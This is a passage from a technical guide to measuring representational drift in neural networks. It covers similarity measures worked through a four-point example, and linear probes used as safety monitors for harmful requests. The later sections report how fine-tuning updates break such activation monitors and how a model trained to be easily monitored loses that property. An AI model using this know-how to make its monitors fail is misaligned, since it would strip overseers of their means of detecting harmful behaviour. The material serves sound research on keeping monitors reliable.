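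Measured performance can vary even when the model has not changed, which matters because the definition of drift requires stable performance. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size, always choosing the most likely next token. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points under bfloat16 and zero under float32. With variation that large, an apparent loss of skill between two checkpoints could be a rounding effect.

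The simplest remedy is to run the probe set by itself, in the same batches every time. This isn't possible on a server that also handles other people's requests. According to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), the same request gets different answers mainly because server load, and hence batch size, varies. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, has a setting that makes results independent of the batch. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, this setting is still in beta and may slow the server down. Running the model in float32 also helps but takes more memory. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues store each weight in 2 bytes and calculate in float32, which uses 4.

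Software updates can cause larger errors than rounding. TransformerLens, a library for recording the activity of language models, used to adjust a model's weights by default when loading it, for example by centring some of them. The new loading method in version 3 leaves the weights unchanged. An experimenter who switched methods in the middle of a run could see a sudden jump in the recorded vectors even though the model had not changed. After any update, it is wise to record the reference checkpoint again and compare it with the old recording. If the two differ, the experimenter should either go back to the old version or re-record all the saved checkpoints.

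When a study averages the responses to a class of inputs, the average depends on which inputs were sampled, and this adds another kind of noise. To control for it, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2024), in *Continual learning in artificial neural networks as a computational framework*, split the responses from one phase of training into random halves. They correlated the two halves with each other, and then with halves from other phases. Only a drop below the within-phase correlation counts as movement. The method suits comparisons with animal experiments, where no response is exactly repeatable.

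### Probing on a copy

With a conversation or a working agent, the experimenter puts the probe questions to a disposable copy. For example, *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how AI assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, saved one long conversation at four points and put the same questions to the assistant from each point. Each question needs a fresh copy, because otherwise the first question may affect the answer to the second.

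Reprocessing a long conversation for each of 1,000 questions would be slow. Language models store intermediate results for text they have already processed in a key-value cache, and the experimenter can copy that cache and process only the new question. David and colleagues used a copied cache to add a short fixed text after a user's message and take their reading there, without showing the text to the user. But LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists reusing cached text and changing batches as sources of varying results. The script should therefore either use the cache at every checkpoint or not use it at all.

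Copying an agent requires more than copying its transcript. To test how coding agents cope with changes mid-task, *SWE-Shift* (2026) saves the agent's working files, the state of the program that controls it, its available tools, its recorded history, its settings and its counters. The copy also needs its own memory store, as a restarted agent does. Otherwise it may write the probe question into the original's notes, where the original could find it days later.

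A copy of an agent should have no working connection to email, payments or the internet while it answers probe questions, because deleting the copy can't reverse some of its effects. *L3M* (2026) describes a system that can return an agent to an earlier turn and restore its files, but it can't undo a web request that has already left the machine. If a question requires a tool, the experimenter can supply a recorded reply.

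Copying a run takes little computation if the system logs every event. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), a new branch reuses the stored replies of models and tools up to the branching point, so nothing runs twice and the original continues undisturbed. Because those replies are stored as text, the model still has to process the context before its representations can be recorded. Running programs are harder to copy, because restarting them from files takes time and memory. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) proposes copying the live session instead. Most probe questions don't require a live copy, since the model only has to read the context and the question.

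### Software and public checkpoints

Several maintained libraries can do the recording step. One is nnsight (version 0.8.4, November 2026), which works with any PyTorch model and can run models remotely if they are too large for the user's machine. In GPT-2, for instance, `model.transformer.h[6].output[:, -1].save()` saves the vector at the last token. The 6 refers to the seventh layer because counting starts at zero, so it is easy to record the wrong layer.

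TransformerLens gives many kinds of model the same interface. Larson's *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) reports that the April 2026 release supports 48 model architectures and wraps a model's original implementation, whereas earlier versions rebuilt it. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* shows that users can name one layer and save only that layer's activity. The layer names changed in the new version, but the old ones still work in a compatibility mode. vLLM-Lens, from a UK government repository, records activity while a vLLM server handles many requests at once. It is faster but less flexible, and its developers recommend the other two libraries to users who need more freedom.

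Tools for the later steps are less mature. *Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA)*, code by numpee, compares two networks as they run, without storing their vectors. It has ten recorded changes and no release, and its developer tested it mostly on one family of image networks. It also needs both models loaded, so it doesn't fit a script that saves vectors for later. The common comparison measures take only a few lines of code, so an experimenter may do better to write them and test them on vectors with a known answer, such as a set of vectors and a copy of it with two units swapped.

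For continual learning, *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (Mattdl, 2022) provides code that tracks how far a network's features move after every training step, while most tools test only between tasks. Tests with this code showed that common methods temporarily lose performance while learning a new task, which a test at the end of the task would miss. The code has not been updated since April 2023 and comes without support, so it is more useful as an example to copy than as a tool to install.

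Experimenters who can't train a large model can practise on public ones. The Pythia models, including the extra seeds in PolyPythias, and the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI come with checkpoints from many points in their training. These checkpoints are useful for testing a script and estimating the floor, but less useful for studying drift itself, because the models were still improving for much of their training and many of the changes come from learning.

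### Matching neurons across days

Each unit in an artificial network keeps its index from one checkpoint to the next, so it is easy to track. Neuroscientists who image a brain have to identify each cell again in every day's images. They outline the cells they can see each day, align the images from different days to correct for shifts and distortions of the tissue, and pair the outlines by position and neighbourhood, as Driscoll and colleagues did.

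Matching the wrong cells across days makes drift look larger than it is. Suppose a cell's responses on two days have a true correlation of 0.9, and the responses of unrelated cells have a correlation of zero. The average correlation is then about 0.86 if 5 per cent of the pairs are wrong, and 0.72 if 20 per cent are. Images taken a month apart are usually harder to align than images from consecutive days, so the errors can grow with the lag and look like a gradual change in the brain. One test is to repeat the analysis with only the most certain matches. If the measured drift shrinks, wrong matches may have caused part of it.

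Selection can also make drift look smaller. Some methods find cells by their activity, so they miss cells that have fallen silent, which are among the clearest examples of change. Using similar activity as a criterion for matching cells is worse, because it favors matches in which activity has stayed the same.

Artificial networks avoid these problems only as long as each unit keeps its identity. The partial resets in McCutcheon and colleagues' training method can turn a unit into something quite different while its number stays the same. Experimenters who use such a method should log every reset so they can separate the change it causes from the gradual change in the other units. Networks trained from different seeds have no natural matching between their units, so unit 17 in one has no special relation to unit 17 in another.

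## Measuring how far a representation has moved

After saving the vectors from two checkpoints, the experimenter can use one of several formulas to calculate how much they differ. These formulas can lead to completely different conclusions about the same two recordings, because each is unaffected by certain kinds of change.

### Four items and two concepts

Let X be the table of vectors from the earlier checkpoint, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of p units. Y is the same table from the later checkpoint. An example with two units and four inputs is small enough to check by hand. At the earlier checkpoint, the inputs lie at

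(2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1).

The sign of the first coordinate encodes concept A, and the sign of the second encodes concept B. For instance, A could be whether a statement is true and B whether it is about medicine. A linear probe for A only has to check whether the first coordinate is positive.

Suppose the later checkpoint differs in one of four ways. All the points may have rotated around the origin by 30 degrees, or by 75 degrees. Their second coordinate may have shrunk to a tenth of its size, or become zero. Only the last change destroys information, because (2, 1) and (2, −1) both become (2, 0).

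### Comparing each input with its earlier self

Cosine similarity compares the directions of an input's two vectors, x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The experimenter calculates it for every input and takes the average.

Rotating the items by 30 degrees gives a cosine of 0.87 for every item. A frozen probe for A still gets 4 of 4 right, since (2, 1) has moved to (1.23, 1.87) and its first number is still positive. Rotating by 75 degrees gives a cosine of 0.26 and moves (2, 1) to (−0.45, 2.19), so the frozen probe gets only 2 of 4. A frozen probe for B drops to 2 of 4 at 30 degrees. The probe for A works up to about 63 degrees and the probe for B only up to about 27, because the items lie twice as far apart along A as along B. At the same cosine, a frozen probe can therefore work for one concept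 and fail for another.

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so it stays at 1 if every vector doubles. The relative distance in the recording script does change. Cosine can also understate movement when all the vectors share a large component. If every item had a third coordinate of 20, a 75-degree rotation of the first two would give a cosine of 0.99, although the frozen probe for A would still get 2 of 4 items right. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint's average vector from both tables fixes this and leaves any later shift of the whole set visible.

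Neuroscientists often use population-vector correlation instead. They take the activity of all the recorded cells at one point in a task and correlate it with the activity of the same cells at that point on another day. This is the cosine after subtracting from each vector its own average across units:

r(x, y) = cos(x − mean of x, y − mean of y).

Correlation does not change if every cell becomes more active by the same amount. In the toy network, the change from (2, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 2) gives a cosine of 0.2 but a correlation of −1. The four-item example is too small for this measure because it has only two units, and a correlation across two units is always 1 or −1 when it is defined.

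Both measures suit questions about particular units. They count a rotation of the representation as movement, which is right if a frozen probe or another fixed component reads those units.

### Comparing the arrangement of the inputs

Other measures compare how the inputs lie relative to one another. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts with a matrix of the distances between every pair of inputs, D_X, and does the same for the later checkpoint. It then correlates the two sets of distances, usually by rank:

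RSA(X, Y) = rank correlation of the n(n − 1)/2 distances in D_X with those in D_Y.

In the example, the six distances are 2, 2, 4, 4, 4.47 and 4.47. Rotation changes none of them, so RSA stays at 1. When the second coordinate becomes zero, the two shortest distances fall to 0 and the other four all become 4. The rank correlation is then 0.87, while an ordinary correlation would be 0.98. The distance matrix is more useful than either correlation because it shows which pairs of inputs have merged.

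Experimenters sometimes average the inputs in each category before they compute distances, which can hide a change completely. For example, averaging the four items by concept A gives (2, 0) and (−2, 0) both before and after B is erased.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖, where QᵀQ = I,

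d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*.

For a table X, ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Q is a rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches space in perpendicular directions. Experimenters usually subtract each column's average and then divide each table by its length, ‖X‖. The distance then runs from 0 to about 1.41 and is unaffected by overall size, so they should report any growth in the vectors separately. In the example, both rotations give 0 and erasing B gives 0.46. The best Q can also serve as the map for realignment.

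Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so going from one checkpoint to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. An experimenter can therefore compare the total length of a run's path with its net movement. If ten steps of 0.1 end only 0.2 from the start, the representation has mostly wandered. Some popular scores don't permit this comparison. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) found that one common score, based on adding up correlations, violated the triangle inequality for about 10 per cent of 100,000 randomly sampled pairs of networks.

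Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, is probably the best known of these measures. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) runs from 0 to 1. Like normalised Procrustes distance, it is unaffected by rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling the whole set, or by reordering the units. Both rotations in the example therefore give 1. For the erasure of B, XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal, while YᵀY and XᵀY both have 16 and 0. The CKA is therefore 256 / (16.49 × 16) = 0.97.

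Neighbour overlap measures local arrangement, meaning which inputs are close together. It is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same at both checkpoints. Changes that leave each input with the same nearest neighbours do not affect it. With k = 1, for example, it stays at 1 when B disappears, because (2, 1) and (2, −1) were already each other's nearest neighbours.

### Measuring what has been lost

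Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a representation really uses. One version, the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. These components are perpendicular directions, ordered from the greatest spread to the least. In the example the variances are in the ratio 16 to 4, so the effective rank is 400/272 = 1.47. It stays there after either rotation and falls to 1 when B disappears. Some researchers use a formula based on entropy, which gives 1.65 for the same points, so a report should state which one it used. Effective rank doesn't depend on what the dimensions mean. If an unrelated concept replaced B with the same spread, the number would be unchanged.

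For the share of inactive units, McCutcheon and colleagues' threshold of a tenth of the layer's average gives

share = (units with average activity below 0.1 × layer average) / p,

using absolute values where activity can be negative. Erasing B makes the second unit inactive, so the share is 50 per cent. But the share is also 50 per cent when the second coordinate only shrinks to a tenth, although that unit still carries B perfectly. And if the points rotated by 45 degrees after the erasure, both units would be active again and the share would return to zero, while the effective rank would stay at 1. A low share therefore doesn't guarantee that the representation has kept its dimensions.

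Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, introduced a measure called representation discrepancy:

D = min over T of max over i of ‖xᵢ − T yᵢ‖.

T can be any linear map, so it can stretch and shear the later vectors as well as rotate them. D is the largest error on any single input under the best such map. D is 0 for both rotations, and also for shrinking B, because T can stretch B back. Erasing B gives a D of 1, because the items at (2, 1) and (2, −1) both move to (2, 0). Any map then sends them to the same point, and the error is smallest when that point is halfway between their old positions, at a distance of 1 from each.

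If D is small, a refitted probe can do about as well on the later representations as on the earlier ones, because T can become part of the probe. The measure works in only one direction, so it doesn't increase when the later representation gains information.

Kim and colleagues derived an upper limit on D that rises as the network learns more tasks, peaks slightly above its final level and then settles. They also trained image networks on 50 small tasks in sequence and measured how much accuracy refitted probes lost on the first task. This loss of accuracy grew over roughly the next ten tasks and then stayed within a band. Deeper layers lost more and levelled off sooner, and wider networks took longer to level off. These experiments concern forgetting, since they don't require stable performance. A plateau in D doesn't mean that the vectors have stopped moving, since the derivation assumes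 that the unaligned distance in the layer below keeps growing in proportion to the number of tasks.

With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, some T will almost always fit perfectly, even if the two tables are unrelated. Kornblith and colleagues showed more generally that a statistic unchanged by any invertible linear map can't measure meaningful similarity when there are more dimensions than inputs. Experimenters can use more inputs, or fit T on part of the probe set and measure its error on the rest.

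### The example as a whole

| | Rotated 30° | Rotated 75° | B shrunk to a tenth | B set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| RSA (rank correlation) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Effective rank (1.47 before) | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inactive units | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Representation discrepancy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
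| Frozen probe for A | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Frozen probe for B | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 (guessing) |
| Refitted probe for A | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Refitted probe for B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 (guessing) |

No single measure is enough. The 75-degree rotation is the worst change by cosine, even though it loses no information, and the complete loss of B looks milder than a 30-degree rotation. CKA is almost identical for the last two columns, although B is readable in one and gone in the other. Representation discrepancy separates those two cases, but it can't show that the rotations broke the old probes. A sensible minimum is one measure that responds to rotation, one that doesn't, and a probe for each concept that matters.

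### Published tests of CKA

In the example, CKA barely changes when B is erased because CKA squares the variances. Concept A has four times the variance of B, so it has sixteen times the influence. Erasing A instead of B would lower CKA to 0.24. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that, in general, CKA depends on the square of the variance of a component that changes, while a score closely related to Procrustes distance depends on the variance itself.

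Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed the same effect in the language model BERT. They deleted principal components from its last layer, smallest first, and counted the change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between models trained from different seeds. CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97 per cent of the components, when the accuracy of a refitted sentiment probe had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent (chance is 50). Procrustes distance reached its threshold after they had deleted about 85 per cent of the components, when accuracy was 70 per cent.

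That threshold is much too generous for a drift study, which compares a network with its own past and should use the test-retest floor instead. Against the rounding noise that Khatri measured, a CKA of 0.97 could well be clear evidence of change. Ding and colleagues' result still matters because it shows that a small drop in CKA can accompany a large loss of information.

*Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that removing the largest component alone reduced CKA to 0.27 and a Procrustes score to 0.39 in artificial data with a few dominant directions.

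CKA can also fall sharply when little of importance has changed. If the item at (2, 1) moves out to (1000, 1) and the others stay put, both frozen probes still classify all four items correctly, but CKA drops to 0.41. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proved that moving part of a set far enough has this effect in general, and that with thousands of inputs one distant point can bring CKA close to zero. In an image classifier, the paper's experiments moved the vectors for one class of pictures in a direction that left the classes just as separable. CKA fell towards zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the old and the new vectors with over 90 per cent accuracy.

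Davari and colleagues then trained a network to produce CKA values of their choice between its layers. They could make all the layers look similar or dissimilar while test accuracy fell from 85.9 per cent to about 85.4. Ordinary training doesn't aim at CKA values, so this doesn't show how often such distortions occur. But they cite earlier work in which a few dominant data points produced a prominent CKA pattern in large networks. A simple precaution is to recompute CKA without the few inputs that have the longest vectors.

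A third weakness is that CKA is too high when units outnumber inputs. For two unrelated tables of independent random numbers, each with n inputs and p units, its expected value is roughly p / (n + p). With 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.80. Real representations use fewer effective dimensions, so their baseline is usually lower, but it's seldom zero. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version of CKA to correct this.

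Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any similarity measure. The experimenter shuffles the rows of Y so that each input is paired with the wrong one, recomputes the score, and repeats this 200 times or so. If τ is the level that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

max((score − τ) / (maximum score − τ), 0).

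When τ is 0.80, the correction reduces a raw CKA of 0.90 to 0.50. Gröger and colleagues used the correction to test the claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they improve. The correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

### Recent comparisons of the measures

No measure has come out best overall. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) compared new measures with 24 existing ones on a public benchmark of 14 network designs, and reports that performance depends heavily on the task. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), RSA was best at telling families of models apart. Among measures that first fit one network to another, those allowing more flexible maps did worse. This favours starting with a less flexible measure, although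 telling model families apart is a different problem from tracking one model over time.

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, argue that the choice of measure matters less than the choice of inputs. They tested how well 27 representations of speech reproduced the acoustic arrangement of vowels, which is known independently of any model. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ranked the 27 almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Without the untrained and other control networks, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

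They then varied which English vowels they compared. Pre-trained models beat simple spectral features by 0.0545, but two random selections of five vowels gave margins that differed by 0.146 on average. The number of vowels had no measurable effect on the average margin. These figures come from one domain. A fixed probe set prevents the selection from changing during a run, but the choice of set may still determine how much drift an experimenter finds, so each set drawn at the start needs its own plot.

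### Plotting similarity against lag

For each layer L and each lag ℓ, the experimenter averages the similarity over all pairs of checkpoints that far apart:

S_L(ℓ) = average over t of s(X_t, X_(t+ℓ)),

where s is the chosen measure and X_t is the table for layer L at checkpoint t. Suppose the four points rotate by 15 degrees between checkpoints. The cosine curve falls from 0.97 at lag 1 to 0.87 at lag 2, 0.26 at lag 5 and 0 at lag 6, while the CKA curve stays flat at 1. Together they show that the points are turning as a group. CKA alone would suggest that nothing had happened.

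Averaging over pairs makes sense only if the pace of change is similar throughout the run. A grid showing the similarity of every checkpoint to every other makes this easy to check. If drift slows down, the cells near the diagonal show higher similarity towards the end of the run, and the experimenter should plot separate curves for the earlier and later parts. For 200 checkpoints, the grid contains 19,900 pairs per layer. *Examining Changes in Internal Representations of Continual Learning Models Through Tensor Decomposition* (Aswani, Guesmi and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach, which stacks units, inputs and checkpoints into one three-dimensional block and looks for patterns in it. The paper reports that this did not directly reveal specialised groups of neurons, so simple curves are a better place to start.

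Each plot should use one measure, with one curve per layer and two horizontal lines. The upper line is the test-retest floor, expressed as a similarity, and the lower line is the average similarity after shuffling the inputs. If the upper line is at 0.995, the lower line at 0.80 and the curve at 0.90, the curve has fallen about halfway from an unchanged representation to an unrelated one, even though the raw score looks high. The lower line varies with layer width and with the measure, so raw scores from two plots aren't directly comparable.

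Drift is likely to differ between layers. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared vision networks trained from different seeds and found that early layers matched best. On unusual versions of the images, the early layers still matched about as well, while the deeper ones diverged further. Any unusual inputs in the probe set should therefore have their own curves.

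Kapoor and colleagues also fitted the networks to each other, first by matching single units, then by rotation, and then by any linear map. Rotation worked nearly as well as the linear map. The same sequence is useful for drift. If matching units restores the similarity, the units have swapped roles, as in the toy network. If matching fails but a rotation restores it, the units have mixed but the representation has kept its geometry.

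Reporting only the layer with the most striking result can be misleading. Gröger and colleagues show that the highest score from many layer comparisons is inflated even when the representations are unrelated, and Khaous and Wisniewski attribute 46 per cent of one reported margin to choosing each model's best layer. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting the maximum by shuffling can reverse the order of two comparisons when the baseline differs between layers. A drift study can avoid these problems by comparing each layer with itself and plotting every recorded layer.

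### Putting intervals on the curves

A curve might be different with another probe set or another network. The experimenter should calculate the uncertainty from each separately.

The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of inputs. The experimenter draws n inputs at random from the probe set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the curve using the same draw at every checkpoint. After repeating this 1,000 times, the experimenter takes the middle 95 per cent of the values at each lag as the interval. If the probe set has five wordings of each statement, each draw should select statements and include all five wordings, because treating the wordings as independent would make the interval too narrow.

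Repeated inputs distort measures based on pairs of inputs, because two copies of one input are at distance zero at both checkpoints, which makes the representations look more alike than they are. With RSA, the experimenter can leave out such pairs, but for CKA and Procrustes distance it is simpler to draw random halves of the probe set without repeats. The spread across the halves is roughly the uncertainty of the full-set value, but their average isn't a good estimate of that value, since CKA rises when there are fewer inputs. The interval should therefore be centred on the full-set value.

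Local measures need more inputs to give stable results. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models on samples from 1,000 classes. Most versions of CKA were stable with 10 images per class, but the version most sensitive to close neighbours needed more.

Each run counts as one independent sample of the networks, even if it provides nineteen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. The experimenter therefore calculates a full curve for each seed and resamples whole curves. If ten seeds have an average CKA of 0.80 at some lag, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95 per cent interval for the average is about 0.76 to 0.84. With only three or four seeds, drawing every curve is more honest than calculating an interval. With a single deployed model, the experimenter can calculate only the interval for inputs, which applies to that model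 alone.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Do particular units respond as they did before? | Cosine similarity or population-vector correlation | A large shared component can hide change in the cosine |
| Has the size of the responses changed? | Relative distance, or the ratio of vector lengths | Relative distance also responds to changes of direction |
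| Has the arrangement changed, apart from rotation and overall size? | Procrustes distance | A small distance can still hide the loss of one concept |
| Which inputs have moved closer together or further apart? | The matrix of distances behind RSA | Averaging inputs first can hide changes within a category |
| Have the directions with the greatest variance changed? | Linear CKA, debiased or corrected by shuffling | A few extreme inputs can dominate the result |
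| Do inputs have the same close neighbours? | Neighbour overlap | It depends on k and needs many inputs |
| Is the representation using fewer dimensions? | Effective rank | It doesn't show which concepts were lost |
| Have units fallen silent? | Share of inactive units | A quiet unit may still carry information |
| Could a linear map recover the old representation? | Representation discrepancy, tested on inputs not used to fit the map | It is close to zero by default when units outnumber inputs |
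| Does an old probe still work? | Frozen probe | The answer can differ between concepts |
| Is a concept still readable at all? | Refitted probe | It can succeed where the old probe fails |

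## Following a concept through the run with probes

The measures in the previous section compare whole representations, but a developer often needs to know something narrower, such as whether a monitor for harmful requests still works. A linear probe can test this because it detects a single concept. A probe can stop working for several reasons, and distinguishing them requires more than one probe.

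### Fitting and scoring a probe

To fit a probe for harmful requests, the experimenter collects several hundred harmful and harmless requests and records the model's vector for each at one layer. Most experimenters then standardise the vectors by subtracting each unit's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Logistic regression, a standard fitting method, finds a weight for each unit and an offset b so that the score

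s(x) = w · x + b

tends to be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred requests, the probe could easily fit accidents of the sample, so the method also penalises large weights. The experimenter tests the probe on requests that played no part in fitting it. A frozen probe keeps its weights, its offset and the old averages and standard deviations.

Suppose the probe gives three new harmful requests scores of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and four harmless ones scores of 1, −0.5, −1.5 and −2. The monitor flags any request whose score reaches a threshold. With the threshold at 0, it flags all three harmful requests, a true-positive rate of 100 per cent, and one of the four harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 25 per cent. Raising the threshold to 1.2 would avoid the false alarm but miss one harmful request.

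The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the probe separates the two groups, without depending on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the example, the harmful request scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If an update to the model raises every score by 1, the order of the scores and the AUC stay the same, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold doubles to 50 per cent.

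A high AUC doesn't show that a probe detects the intended concept. Tsatsos (2026) compared probes for harmful requests with classifiers that used only the words of the prompt, in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. On XSTest, a set in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words (killing a computer process, killing a person), the best text classifier had an AUC of 0.73, and the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93. On OR-Bench, a second set from other sources, the text classifier had an AUC of 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84, so for one model the probe had almost no advantage. If a probe mostly detects alarming words, it can show whether the model's representation of those words has drifted, but it provides little information about the representation of harmfulness.

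### Frozen, realigned and refitted probes

At a later checkpoint, the experimenter tests a frozen, a realigned and a refitted probe on the same labelled inputs.

| Frozen probe | Realigned probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The concept is still readable along the old direction |
| Fails | Works | Works | The signal has moved, and a linear map recovers it |
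| Fails | Fails | Works | The map is inadequate, or the network now represents the concept in a new way |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The concept is no longer linearly readable at this layer |

In the four-item example, the 75-degree rotation puts concept A in the second row, and the erasure of concept B puts it in the last row. Even a result in the last row doesn't prove that the network has lost the information, which may survive in another layer or in a form that no weighted sum can recover. The refitted probe may also fail because it had too few examples. To check this, the experimenter can fit a probe at the original checkpoint with the same number of examples.

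Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, pointed out that reordering units, like the swap in the toy network, can look like total forgetting when the output layer stays fixed. They therefore defined representation forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the old task between a probe fitted to its data before the network learns a new task and one fitted after. They trained image networks on everyday objects, then indoor scenes, birds and flowers. With the original output layer, accuracy on the first task fell heavily, but with refitted probes it fell much less, even without any precautions against forgetting. Unlike CKA, this measure shows whether a change made the representation better or worse for the old task.

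Later work on language models found both movement and loss. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that the accuracy of frozen probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three seeds, but a linear map fully restored it. The models had at most 160 million weights, so the speed may not carry over to larger ones. In a separate experiment, Dingeto added a training objective that pulled a model's vectors towards an imperfect reconstruction of themselves. The model predicted text as well as before, but refitted probes also lost accuracy, so measuring text prediction alone would have missed a real loss.

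Dingeto also trained a language model to keep 64 chosen words readable from its vectors, then continued ordinary training without that objective. The AUC of refitted probes fell from 0.98–0.99 to about 0.80 over 2,000 steps, close to the level for a model never trained with the objective. Most of the fall came in the first 250 steps. This was a single run, but it suggests that developers who train a model to be easy to monitor can't assume it will stay that way.

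### Realignment step by step

Realignment doesn't require labels, but it does require the same inputs to pass through both checkpoints.

1. Choose alignment inputs that played no part in fitting the probe and won't be used to test it.
2. Record their vectors at the earlier checkpoint (table X) and the later one (table Y), with the inputs in the same order.
3. Subtract each column's average from both tables. Then find the matrix T that brings YT as close as possible to X.
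4. Test the map on pairs held back from the fitting.
5. For each new input, subtract the later averages from its vector, multiply by T and add the earlier averages. Apply the frozen probe to the result.
6. Repeat the procedure with the rows of X shuffled, so that each later vector is paired with the wrong earlier one. The old probe should now fail.

For step 3, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, use least squares, which minimises the total squared error. A common variant called ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large entries:

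T = (YᵀY + λI)⁻¹ YᵀX.

The penalty helps prevent the meaningless perfect fits that occur when units outnumber inputs. A stricter alternative allows only a rotation or reflection, using the matrix Q from the Procrustes distance. In Dingeto's experiments, which used about 7,000 pairs, rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Full recovery also needed stretching or shearing along about 16 to 64 directions.

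A map can also hide a change that matters. Suppose a model comes to represent true medical statements the way it used to represent false ones, and vice versa. The frozen probe's AUC would then fall well below 0.5, as happens with some probes during a conversation. A map fitted on those statements would swap the two groups back, and the realigned probe would appear to work perfectly. It is therefore safer to fit the map on neutral inputs and check the frozen probe's result first.

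### How often updates break a probe

The largest test so far is *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan fitted probes to two language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. Four kinds of probe detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse as opposed to safe ones that resemble them. Duan fitted five probes at each of six layers in each model, using different samples of the training data.

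Five of the twelve kinds of update used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Three used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals unchanged, and three merged those extra weights into the originals. The last used QLoRA, which trains extra weights on top of a quantised model. Some quantised versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and sample. Before the main run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 and an operational failure as a final AUC below 0.70.

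| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activity | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

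Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to keep a model's outputs the same, and it seems to leave most of the representation in place too. The LoRA and merged LoRA versions failed in almost exactly the same combinations, so the failures came from the trained weights rather than from how the software applied them.

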